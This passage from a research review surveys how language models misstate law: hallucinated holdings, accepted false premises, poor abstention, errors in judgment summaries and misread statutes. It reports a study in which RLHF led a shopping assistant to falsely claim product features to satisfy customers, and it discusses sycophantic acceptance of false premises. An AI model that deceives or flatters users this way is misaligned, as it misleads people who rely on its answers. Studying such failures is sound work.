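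Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the older model as well as the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead.

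The dispute suggests that RLHF is most likely to reward persuasive errors when the rater or reward model can't check the answer. In a reading test, it is a bug if the reward model never sees the passage, but a rater who compares two accounts of an obscure judgment without access to the opinion is in much the same position. This is an inference, since neither team tested legal answers.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied missing information more directly. An AI shopping assistant had to tell a customer whether a product had a requested feature. The assistant's data either confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or left the question open. The team compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

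When the data didn't show whether the product had the feature, the original model claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases and expressed uncertainty in 62.3%. After RLHF, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 84.5% of cases and expressed uncertainty in 9.7%. When the data showed that the feature was absent, false claims that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

Liang and colleagues also asked the model the same thing as a multiple-choice question and used its answer probabilities to estimate its internal beliefs. They conclude that RLHF mainly weakened the link between these beliefs and what the assistant told customers, and damaged the beliefs themselves less. If that holds more widely, a model's probabilities could reveal doubt that its prose leaves out. The experiment used a small model and a sales setting in which good news pleases the customer, so the percentages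 are weak evidence about current legal assistants.

### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline questions about people. They found features, or patterns of internal activity, that are active by default and push the model towards declining. Familiar names activate other features that suppress these. The model correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for "Michael Batkin", an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

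In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models, using films, cities, songs and basketball players as the entities. Strengthening the features for unknown entities made a model refuse questions about known ones, and strengthening the features for known entities made it invent facts about unknown ones.

This could explain why a model answers a question about a famous case even when it lacks the fact requested. A model might recognise the name *Marbury v. Madison* and give a page number for a quotation without knowing where the quotation appears. But neither team tested case names, and Anthropic's method recovers only part of the computation behind an answer. The models are also small and old by current standards, and newer ones may work differently.

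### Questions built on a mistake

Sometimes a model should reject the question. Dahl and colleagues tested whether the four models from their recall tests would do so. They asked about the dissent of a judge who had not dissented, or for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case it had never overruled. They accepted any response that didn't supply the requested information.

When asked questions with a false premise, PaLM 2 gave the requested answer 99% of the time, GPT-4 69% and GPT-3.5 52%. Some of these questions asked when a case had been overruled, although it never had been. GPT-4 gave a year for 53% of those cases, GPT-3.5 for 82% and PaLM 2 for all of them. Llama 2 accepted the false premise in only 2% of all the questions, but it often avoided the premise by denying that a real case or judge existed. In one version of the recall tests, it had denied the existence of every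 real case. Its low score therefore doesn't show that it could recognise a false premise.

Dahl and colleagues treat these errors as a kind of sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's belief that it would otherwise reject. But they did not test whether the models would otherwise have rejected the premise. GPT-4 had named the wrong author for about 80% of Supreme Court opinions, so in many cases it probably could not have said who dissented either. To tell deference from ignorance, a tester would first have to ask a neutral question, such as whether the judge dissented, and compare the answer with the response to the loaded question.

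A model's wrong answers would do less harm if its confidence in them were low. To estimate confidence, Dahl and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how often they agreed with the model's most likely answer. They then computed the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 was the most accurate in the recall tests, but it was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5.

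People without a lawyer are especially likely to ask questions that contain a legal mistake. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019. In state courts, which receive about twenty million civil cases a year, the share is around three quarters. A tenant might ask how to enforce a right that exists only in popular belief. Lou and Shin think the most worrying outcome, and probably the most common, is that the model accepts the false premise and builds its answer on it.

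Self-represented users may leave out facts that matter, and a model may fill the gaps with assumptions and give advice that doesn't fit the real facts. Lou and Shin describe this as a plausible risk but don't measure how often it happens. The legal benchmarks they examined can't be used to measure it, because experts organize the facts and remove irrelevant details before the model sees a question. Lou and Shin do cite a general study by Yang and colleagues (2025), in which models silently assumed values for missing details and answered anyway 41.1% of the time.

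### When the right holding is missing

Demir tested what models do when the authority they need is not among their options. The test uses CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites a case, with the parenthetical that states the holding left blank. The model must choose between the holding the court wrote and four others taken from citations with similar wording.

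Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 test questions, stating that none of the listed holdings is the right one. In 1,670 questions chosen at random, Demir also replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. It was wrong for the other 3,644 questions.

In one altered question, a court declines to introduce a remedy when the only reason to do so is that it looks fairer to the appellant in hindsight. The court cites *In re Bernal*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2000. All six generative models chose the replacement holding, which concerns claims and remedies that a party failed to raise in time.

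Demir compared these six with four models of a newer type, called System One decision models, which are also built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The company TypeSafe makes the first of them, Jev, and trains it to give probabilities that match actual outcomes. In the table, a wrong pick means choosing a holding when none was right, and a false abstention means choosing "none" when the right holding was among the options. The accuracy column shows results from the original five-option test.

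| Model | Type | Original accuracy | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
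| Mistral Small 2603 | generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where none of the options was correct. They were mostly small or cheap models, and each ran at its lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. They had to reply with only an option key, so they couldn't hedge or explain. The results may not carry over to larger models that have room to reason.

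Accuracy hides much of the difference between models because it scores each answer as either right or wrong. With the sixth option added, pplx-decider scored 73.1% and d1-ultra 73.6%. But pplx-decider picked a wrong holding in about 940 of the 1,670 altered questions, compared with about 685 for d1-ultra. pplx-decider made up the difference on the unaltered questions, where it seldom abstained. A lawyer who cares mainly about avoiding false citations would prefer d1-ultra.

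Jev had the fewest wrong picks of the ten, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the answerable questions. A model that always abstained would make no wrong picks but would be useless. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir tested separately, picked a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the altered questions but abstained on 58.1% of the answerable ones.

A fairer comparison holds the false-abstention rate constant, which users of a decision model can do by choosing how high the probability of "none" must be before the model abstains. When Demir set pplx-decider to Gemini's false-abstention rate of 4.2%, it recognised 57.7% of the questions with no right holding, while Gemini recognised 62.2%. At least at that rate, the best generative model was better than any decision model at telling the two kinds of question apart. The advantage of decision models is that users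 can adjust them.

Generative models can state their confidence in words if asked, but this worked poorly in a pilot with GPT-6 Luna. The pilot used 1,000 questions, and the model picked a holding for 60% of those that had no right one. Its average stated confidence in these wrong picks was 91%. Demir could reduce the errors by rejecting every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, but finding a threshold that works requires a set of questions with known answers.

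Demir thinks the two kinds of model fail differently because developers reward generative models for answering and decision models for accurate probabilities during training. The table only partly supports this. Two of the four decision models chose a holding in more than half of the altered questions, and Gemini did so less often than three of the four.

Retraining Qwen3-8B provides better evidence that training matters. Demir trained it on 10,000 questions, with their correct answers, from a version of CaseHOLD in which "none" was sometimes right. False abstentions fell from 58.1% to 7.2%, while wrong picks rose from 21.8% to 38.1%. Both figures are close to Gemini's, so a small model can learn to abstain about as well as the best generative model in the test. But when "none" was right, the correct holding was missing for the same artificial reason in both the training and test questions.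 In practice, an authority may be unusable because a court has overruled it or it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, and Demir did not test these situations.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

A lawyer could also ask two models and accept an answer only if they agree. Demir tried this with Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider on 3,720 of the questions. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of them. Requiring agreement cut this to 9.4% and added about 1% to the cost. However, the share of questions that went to a person even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

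The rule therefore avoids 9.0 wrong citations per hundred questions but adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews. It is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, a condition that most legal work would easily meet. The reviewer's full workload is larger than 12.7%, because Demir counts a question sent for review as correct if it had no right holding, and someone still has to review those questions.

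Even with the rule, nearly one question in ten ended in a wrong citation. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models is to send more than half of all questions to a person, which brings wrong citations down to about 2% or less. Demir chose the factor of ten for illustration because nobody appears to have measured the real ratio.

### Whether the models were remembering the cases

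CaseHOLD consists of public court opinions from before 2021, so the models may have seen the cases in training. Arvin (2025) tested this by having a language model replace every case name and citation with a plausible invented one. According to Demir, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.744 to 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

Demir repeated the check on 406 questions with all ten models and found that anonymising the cases lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Removing only the citation of the case in question lowered it by 0.5 to 5.2 points. But when Demir showed the models only that citation from the passage, they chose the right holding 34.7% to 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The best models had therefore learned a good deal of case law but mostly did not need it when they had the passage.

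These checks used the original five-option questions, so they do not show whether memory helps a model detect that the true holding is missing, or whether a familiar case name makes it more likely to choose a wrong holding. They also don't rule out that the models had seen the passages themselves.

### Whether reasoning helps

Demir kept reasoning to a minimum, but *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that more reasoning would help. Lou and Shin report its finding that fine-tuning models for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in the subjects that the training targeted. Larger models brought little improvement.

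This would make sense if developers train reasoning by rewarding correct final answers and giving nothing for declining, since guessing would then earn more reward than declining during training. But AbstentionBench compared models with and without reasoning training, which is different from letting a trained model reason for longer. Its models are also older than most of those Demir tested. To settle this for legal authority, someone would have to run the altered CaseHOLD questions at several reasoning settings.

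Other tests also suggest that it is hard to get models to abstain. Demir cites a test on arguments from precedent in which most models produced an argument even though they were instructed to stop if it had no factual basis. Lou and Shin cite Joren and colleagues (2025), who gave leading commercial models documents that lacked the information needed to answer a question. The models often hallucinated instead of abstaining, and they became more confident as they received more text that still didn't answer the question.

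## How a model misstates a judgment it has been given

When a lawyer gives a chatbot the full text of a judgment to summarize, the summaries still contain errors, and some of these errors change what the case stands for. Gaps in training can't fully explain a wrong holding here, because the model doesn't have to recall the case. It is also better placed than the models in Demir's test that had to choose a holding when none fitted, because the right answer is in the text.

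### What the errors look like

In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) had models summarise US Supreme Court opinions. One was Mistral 7B, a small open model that they had trained further on the Court's official summaries. It wrote that the trial court in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) had ruled for a prisoner on death row and held the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional. The trial court had in fact rejected all his arguments.

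GPT-4 Turbo made a subtler mistake about *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which a student displayed a flag with a peace symbol taped to it. The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the state had a valid interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol, and ruled for the student anyway. The model wrote that the Court had rejected this interest. A lawyer who relied on the summary would think the Court had settled a question it left open.

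A model can also turn a losing party's argument into the court's ruling. *Hallucination-Free* gives an example from Westlaw's AI research tool. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had rejected a defendant's claim that a statute was unconstitutional, but the tool answered that the court had found the entire section unconstitutional. The tool had also misread a Supreme Court holding about a single subsection as covering the whole section.

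Sometimes a model adds law that isn't in the judgment or negates part of a ruling. *One Law, Many Languages* (2023) compared four models' summaries of a leading Swiss decision from 2017. All four imitated the official style convincingly. But Claude 2 cited Article 137 of the Swiss Civil Code, which had been out of force since 2011 and did not appear in the input. GPT-3.5 inserted "kein" ("no") into its account of a ruling about hypothetical income, negating a crucial part.

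These models are all several generations old, and a handful of examples can't show how often such errors occur.

### Testing models on altered claims

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, measured how well newer models recognise such misstatements. Their test, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims about decisions that the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, issued in 2024 and 2025. Each claim is written as a parenthetical, as in CaseHOLD. The model receives the full decision and one claim, and must label the claim supported, refuted (the decision contradicts it) or not found (the decision neither supports nor contradicts it).

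To get the style right, Demir and Canbaz had Gemini 3 Flash extract more than 700 parentheticals from 85 real briefs. They discarded quotations and anything that took little legal inference to check, which left 180 examples. A model then used these examples to write up to ten accurate claims about each of 85 decisions, 849 in all. A model given the full decision altered the accurate claims to produce twice as many refuted ones and an equal number that the decision doesn't address. Demir and Canbaz left out decisions that set off the model's safety filters, such as those describing a homicide in detail, so the set probably has too few serious criminal cases.

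They used seven kinds of alteration. The last column shows how often the seven models they tested chose the right label, on average.

| Alteration | Right label | Example or description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed condition | refuted | "admissible if" becomes "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Reversed outcome | refuted | "affirmed" becomes "reversed" | 96% |
| Swapped name | refuted | another statute, judge or co-defendant from the same opinion | 91% |
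| Swapped opinion | refuted | a dissent's view presented as the majority's, or the reverse | 86% |
| Added detail | not found | a plausible sentence length or filing date | 81% |
| Added argument | not found | a claim that the court declined to address a point nobody raised | 80% |
| Added citation | not found | a relevant precedent that the decision never cites | 72% |

The models were good at noticing a reversed outcome. They did worse when a claim attributed a dissent to the court, and two of them, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got only 77% of these claims right. A likely reason is that such a claim closely matches a passage in the document and is wrong only about whose opinion the passage comes from, while the judge's name may be several pages away.

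Added citations look like the hardest category, but much of that is due to one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which got 24% of them right. The other six averaged about 83%, almost the same as their 84% on added arguments. (For all three kinds of not-found claim, the averages that Demir and Canbaz report are about two points below the mean of their figures for individual models.)

### The false entailment rate

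For a lawyer checking a brief, some wrong labels are worse than others. If a model labels an invented detail "refuted" when the right label is "not found", the lawyer still gets a warning. If it labels the detail "supported", the lawyer gets none. Demir and Canbaz therefore also report the false entailment rate, the share of unsupported claims that a model marks as supported:

FER = P(model answers "supported" | the claim is refuted or not found)

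The acceptance rate is calculated for refuted and not-found claims separately and for both together. GLM-4.7, for example, accepted 1.18% of the refuted claims and 9.55% of the not-found ones. Since PARCEL has twice as many refuted claims as not-found ones, the overall rate is (2 × 1.18 + 9.55)/3, or 3.97%.

| Model | Accuracy | FER, refuted | FER, not found | FER, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
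| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.37% | 3.67% | 3.47% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.18% | 9.55% | 3.97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.41% | 8.25% | 4.36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 2.95% | 12.60% | 6.17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 6.73% | 13.43% | 8.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.14% | 11.66% | 9.98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.42% | 48.76% | 19.21% |

Together, the models accepted 15.4% of the not-found claims as supported, compared with 4.3% of the refuted ones. Demir and Canbaz conclude that models find it harder to notice missing support than a contradiction. This makes sense, because one passage is enough to refute a claim, whereas a model has to take in the whole opinion to be sure that support is missing. But much of this gap comes from Llama. Without it, the rate drops to 9.9% for not-found claims and stays at 4.3% for refuted ones, and Gemini 3 Flash shows almost no gap.

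How far a lawyer can trust a "supported" verdict depends on both the model's false entailment rate and the share of claims that are unsupported to begin with. Three quarters of the claims in PARCEL are unsupported, and 23% of the claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash marked as supported were actually unsupported. If a brief had 100 claims and only 5 were unsupported, a model with the same false entailment rate of about 10% would wrongly mark one claim as supported in every two such briefs, on average.

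Gemini 3 Flash may owe some of its lead to having helped make the test. It extracted the sample parentheticals and apparently also wrote the claims it later judged. Demir and Canbaz don't mention any review of the finished labels by lawyers. The models tended to fail on different claims. At least three of the seven misjudged each of 290 claims, but all seven misjudged only eight. Demir and Canbaz therefore suggest that combining several models could catch many of the errors.

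PARCEL also tests how well a model checks claims, not how accurately it writes. A model that overlooks 4% of reversed outcomes may reverse far fewer, or more, when it writes its own summary. Unsupported additions seem to be common in generated text. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that they made up 95% of the faithfulness errors in summaries of book-length texts, and distortions of the source made up 5%. The result may not carry over to judgments, but it suggests that the claims PARCEL labels "not found" resemble the errors models actually make.

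### Leaving the scene of an accident

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. Some contained tiny changes, such as a slightly different procedural detail. In other cases, the models accepted a statement that was legally accurate but didn't appear in the decision.

In Demir and Canbaz's main example, the court affirmed an order because a rational jury could have found that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The models had to check the claim "appeal from a criminal conviction involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident" against the decision. The correct label in PARCEL is "not found", because the decision never uses the words "leaving the scene" or "personal injury", but most of the models labeled the claim "supported". Demir and Canbaz call this knowledge leakage, since the models relied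 on what they had learned about the statute in training instead of judging the claim by the decision alone.

Whether this should count as an error is debatable. Section 600(2)(a) does cover drivers who injure someone and leave without stopping to identify themselves, so a judge who looked it up would find the parenthetical confirmed, and a New York lawyer would accept it as a fair description of the case. Demir and Canbaz also gave the models only a minimal prompt that defined the task and the labels. The label is right under the strict rule that the decision's own text must support a claim, but not if the purpose is to find claims that would mislead a court.

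The strict rule still makes sense because the decision gives only a section number, and the model supplied the offence from memory. Subsection 1 of the same section covers accidents that damage property. If a model had confused the two subsections, it could have approved a false description, and nothing in the decision would have exposed the mistake. A model's memory of a statute can also be out of date, as Claude 2's reference to a repealed article of the Swiss code shows. A checking tool could add a fourth label for statements that the opinion supports only in combination with a statute it cites, and ask the user to read that statute.

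Demir and Canbaz don't say how many of the accepted claims were of this kind. The acceptance rate for claims that would mislead someone is probably lower than the measured rate, but nobody knows by how much.

### When memory and the supplied text disagree

In the traffic case, the decision agreed with what the models had learned. The danger is greater when a judgment contradicts it. For example, a model may have been trained on thousands of opinions in which courts enforce a certain type of contract clause, and then be given one in which the court refuses. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, and distinguishes it from a contradiction between two supplied documents and from an inconsistency within the model's own knowledge.

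*Task Matters* (2025) found that all the models it tested did worse when the right answer contradicted what they had learned, except on tasks that required no knowledge. The less plausible the supplied passage, the more likely the models were to answer from memory. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. In one, models given evidence both for and against something they had learned tended to stick with it.

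None of these experiments used judgments. If the results carry over to law, models would be most likely to misread a decision that departs from settled doctrine, because its text is least like what they would predict. PARCEL can't confirm this, because its refuted claims contradict the decision but don't necessarily contradict the general law. A better test would be to alter judgments so that the court reaches a surprising result, then check whether models report that result or the usual one.

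There may be no simple way to make a model follow the supplied text. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of the text to another. An early study identified some that favoured the supplied text and others that favoured memorised knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that later work found heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer the model.

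### How overlap scores miss a reversed outcome

To find out how often models misstate judgments, someone has to compare their summaries with the originals. That is slow and expensive, so for years researchers relied mainly on automatic scores. The most common is ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words that the two summaries share, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

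Suppose the reference is "The court of appeals affirmed the judgment because the officer had no warrant to search the car." It contains 16 pairs of adjacent words. If a model writes the same sentence with "reversed" in place of "affirmed", 14 of the 16 pairs still match, so its ROUGE-2 score is 0.875 out of 1. Another model might write "The appellate judges upheld the ruling, since police lacked a warrant for the vehicle search." This sentence is correct but shares no pair with the reference, so it scores 0.

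In a 300-word summary, changing the decisive word affects only 2 of the 299 pairs of adjacent words and lowers the score by less than 1%. The score gives that word the same weight as any other, as the pretraining loss does.

In *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs for Legal Case Judgement Summarization?*, Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2023) found that models summarizing 100 Indian Supreme Court judgments in their own words sometimes invented names or dates, which older programs that copy important sentences whole can't do. Two models that they had trained further on Indian judgments got the highest ROUGE scores, slightly above those of the older programs, although only the lead on ROUGE-L was statistically significant.

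Deroy and colleagues therefore added scores that compare the summary with the judgment itself. One uses another model to estimate whether each sentence in the summary follows from a sentence in the judgment. The others measure what share of the summary's numbers and names also appear in the judgment. These scores can flag errors like the year 2019 in the summary of a case heard in 1961, or a mention of a New York federal court in the summary of an Indian contempt case.

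These checks can't catch every mix-up. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote that four appellants had been found guilty of contempt of court, but the names it gave were those of the appellants' lawyers. The lawyers' names are in the judgment, so the name check would find nothing wrong. ChatGPT with that prompt had the highest name score of any model in the study, 0.917. Deroy and colleagues looked for errors by hand, mainly in sentences with low consistency scores, and give no overall error rate. They also had to split the judgments into pieces of at most 1,024 words because of the models' limits at the time. Today's models can process a long judgment at once, so they should make fewer mistakes that come from seeing only a fragment.

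### What readers noticed

In Heddaya and colleagues' study, the automatic scores did not match the human readers' judgments. On ROUGE-2, which measures word-pair overlap with the Court's official summaries, the further-trained Mistral model scored 23.0 out of 100 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 19.2. Mistral scored higher partly because its summaries were longer, which gave it more room to repeat the official wording. Its summaries averaged 447 words, GPT-4 Turbo's 321, and the official ones 750. A slightly larger share of GPT-4 Turbo's word pairs appeared in the official summaries, 31.1% compared with 30.1% for Mistral.

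Heddaya and colleagues then paid second- and third-year law students to read the opinions, rank five summaries of each without knowing who or what had written them, and count the false facts in each summary. One summary was the official one, two were by the models, and the others came from Westlaw and Oyez, a free public website. The students made 57 readings of 33 cases. About 20% of the Mistral summaries contained at least one false fact, while GPT-4 Turbo did about as well as the official summaries and Oyez.

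Mistral made more errors but got higher automatic scores than GPT-4 Turbo, which the students mostly preferred, especially for clarity. Even so, the students ranked Mistral's summaries about level with the official ones on completeness, relevance, clarity and legal style. Its false statements evidently did little to lower these ratings, and the difference in accuracy emerged only because the researchers asked for a separate count of errors. The students found only ten errors in the Mistral summaries, and they may have missed some.

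Heddaya and colleagues tried G-Eval, which has GPT-4o rate summaries, and found that its ratings matched the students' rankings no better overall than the older scores did. G-Eval did better on clarity but worse than ROUGE on completeness.

Readers can also miss an error because they judge a summary as a whole. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries of general text that people had rated as faithful but in which five model judges had all flagged the same sentence or sentences as unfaithful. A person checked the flagged sentences one at a time in up to 25 summaries from each of four datasets, and found that 50% to 89% of them were unfaithful, depending on the dataset. A supervising lawyer who judges a generated case summary to be right overall could miss a wrong holding in the same way.

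### What a summary leaves out

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. For *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise the court files of 100 American civil rights lawsuits, most of them filed in 2025. The longest files ran to about 512,000 tokens. Dou and colleagues compared the models' summaries with existing ones by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the remedies sought and any settlement.

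The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6%, meaning about two thirds of its checklist details matched the expert's. Its recall, the share of the expert's details it included, was 55.3%. For ten of the twelve models, precision was at least ten points higher than recall, and Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit more than they hallucinate. The unmatched third of Gemini's details may include correct ones that the expert left out, because the comparison is with the expert's summary rather than the court file.

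Models could often find the details that were missing from the summaries. When they worked through a file in pieces and listed the checklist items, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the best models' summaries. Some of this gain is expected, because a list has more room than a summary. The style of a summary was also a poor guide to its content. GPT-5 scored 59.1 for resemblance to the experts' style and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 71.0, but their overall checklist scores were almost identical, at 54.7 and 55.3.

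Models also struggle to spot omissions. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on statements about Korean cases, including summaries that they had to check against the full judgment. Three attorneys had reviewed the answers. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.933 out of 1 on statements with hallucinated content but only 0.533 on those with omissions, where guessing would score about 0.5. These figures combine four tasks, and the hardest was noticing that a list of precedents was incomplete, so the score for summaries alone may be higher. The models also had to answer in at most 64 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

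In one of the Korean cases, the Supreme Court held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it. The Court rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary that gave the right result but left out why the Supreme Court disagreed with the appeal court and what evidence it had relied on. Another model, A.X 3.1 Light, accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court upheld the appeal court's reasoning and treated capacity as something like a fixed IQ threshold. A reader who knew the outcome could spot the second error immediately but could not tell from the first summary that anything was missing.

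The same difficulty may affect conditions on a legal rule. The models in PARCEL detected 97% of changed conditions, but the altered claims openly contradicted the decision, as when "admissible if" became "admissible regardless of". If a model's summary states only that the evidence was admissible, it omits the condition without contradicting the decision, so a checker might well pass it.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, treat a missing condition as a failure of fidelity, which is whether a report describes its source accurately. They separately score applicability, which is whether the source supports the point the report uses it for. A report can fail on applicability alone if it describes a narrow rule correctly but relies on it for a broader claim. Seven systems that wrote Chinese legal research reports all scored lower on applicability (averages of 0.89 to 0.92) than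 on fidelity (0.92 to 0.96). Some of the systems searched for their sources and others wrote from memory, so the scores don't measure only how well the systems read their sources.

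## How the structure of a statute is misread

It is easy to miss a condition in a statute because the rule and its exceptions are often in different sections. A reader has to look up defined terms, follow cross-references, check whether each exception has its own exceptions, and notice whether "and" or "or" joins a list of conditions. The reader also needs the version of the text that governs the date in question. All this work comes before any dispute about what an ordinary word means or what the legislature intended.

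### A trailer let for five days

An invented Act shows how the parts fit together:

- Section 1: A person who keeps a vehicle on a public road must have a permit.
- Section 2: "Vehicle" includes a trailer.
- Section 3: A trailer is exempt from section 1 unless it is let for hire.
- Section 4: Hire of under seven days does not remove that exemption.

Ana keeps a trailer on a public road and lets it to a neighbour for five days. Section 2 counts a trailer as a vehicle even though it has no engine, so section 1 covers it. Section 3 exempts trailers in general. Letting a trailer for hire normally ends the exemption, but section 4 preserves it when the hire is for less than seven days, so Ana needs no permit.

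"Trailers for hire need permits" is a plausible answer, and a model could back it with accurate quotations from sections 1 to 3. It is wrong for Ana because it drops section 4. For many other trailers it gives the right result:

| Trailer on a public road | Whole Act | Section 4 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Not let for hire | no permit | no permit |
| Let for five days | no permit | permit needed |
| Let for ten days | permit needed | permit needed |

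A test covering only the first and third trailers would not reveal the mistake. A keyword search for "trailer" could also miss section 4, which doesn't contain the word. The reader has to trace "that exemption" back to section 3.

Changing one word can also reverse the answer. If section 3 withdrew the exemption from trailers "let for hire and heavier than 750 kilograms", a light trailer on a long hire would stay exempt. If the "and" were "or", the trailer would need a permit.

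The answer can also depend on when the hire takes place. Suppose the legislature changes "seven days" in section 4 to "three days" from 1 March. A five-day hire in February needs no permit, but the same hire in April needs one.

If a model wrongly tells Ana that she needed a permit in February, there are three likely causes. It may have applied a real traffic law from its training, under which every hired trailer needs a permit, instead of the Act it was given. It may have used the Act but missed the last step in applying it. Or it may have applied the version of section 4 that took effect in March. All three errors produce the same answer, so a tester has to vary the statute, the steps and the date separately to find the cause.

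### From tax law to invented statutes

Much of the early work used SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, which Holzenberger and colleagues released in 2020. It contains nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 short cases about taxpayers. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), the sections are lightly edited so that they are unambiguous and need no outside material. The dataset also includes a hand-written translation of the sections and cases into Prolog, a logic programming language. The Prolog version solves every case correctly, so a model's errors can't be blamed on unclear law.

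In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) gave 100 of the yes-or-no cases to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. With the best of the ten prompts they tried, GPT-3 got 71 cases right, compared with the 50 it would have got by always giving the same answer. When they removed the statute from that prompt, the score fell to 38.

In one case, GPT-3 was asked whether Alice, who had married Bob's father, was related to Bob under section 152(d)(2)(C). Subparagraph (C) covers fathers, mothers and ancestors, while stepparents come under (D). GPT-3 was given the text and correctly identified Alice as Bob's stepmother, but it answered that (C) applied.

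This error could come from misreading the statute or misremembering the tax code. The code was clearly in GPT-3's training data, because the model could name the exact section for eight of the nine SARA texts. But when asked to recite 530 sections from across the US Code, it always wrote in Congress's dry, formal style and never reproduced a section exactly.

To rule out the possibility that GPT-3 was relying on memorized statutes, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote statutes about things that don't exist. In one, section 1001(a) defines a "rolang" as any soultratessly or parkinse. Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly as any oxideney or chastiles, and (c) defines a parkinse as any portle or frestes. Alexis is a portle, so she is a parkinse under (c), and (b) does not apply to her. GPT-3 restated all three definitions almost perfectly but concluded that (b) applied.

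GPT-3 answered 78% of questions about the statutes correctly when each term had two subtypes and the definitions ran two levels deep. With four subtypes per term, accuracy was 69%. GPT-3 did about as well when the same definitions appeared as numbered sentences, so legal formatting was not the problem. Since no model could have memorised these statutes, recall cannot explain the errors.

When the prompt included two solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy on the simplest statutes rose to 100%, which suggests that it had often misunderstood what "applicable" meant rather than failed at the logic. On statutes with three subtypes per term and three levels, it reached only 81% even with the examples, so it still had some difficulty with longer structures.

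The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-3 got 77% right when asked "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" but only 52% when asked "Is Alexis a rolang as per section 1001(b)?" In these tests the person was always a rolang, and the question was only whether the cited subsection made her one. GPT-3 may have answered the easier question of whether she was a rolang at all. Nearly all its errors on the invented-word statutes and sentences (2,204 of 2,272) were answers that a provision applied when it did not.

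### Looking up a subsection

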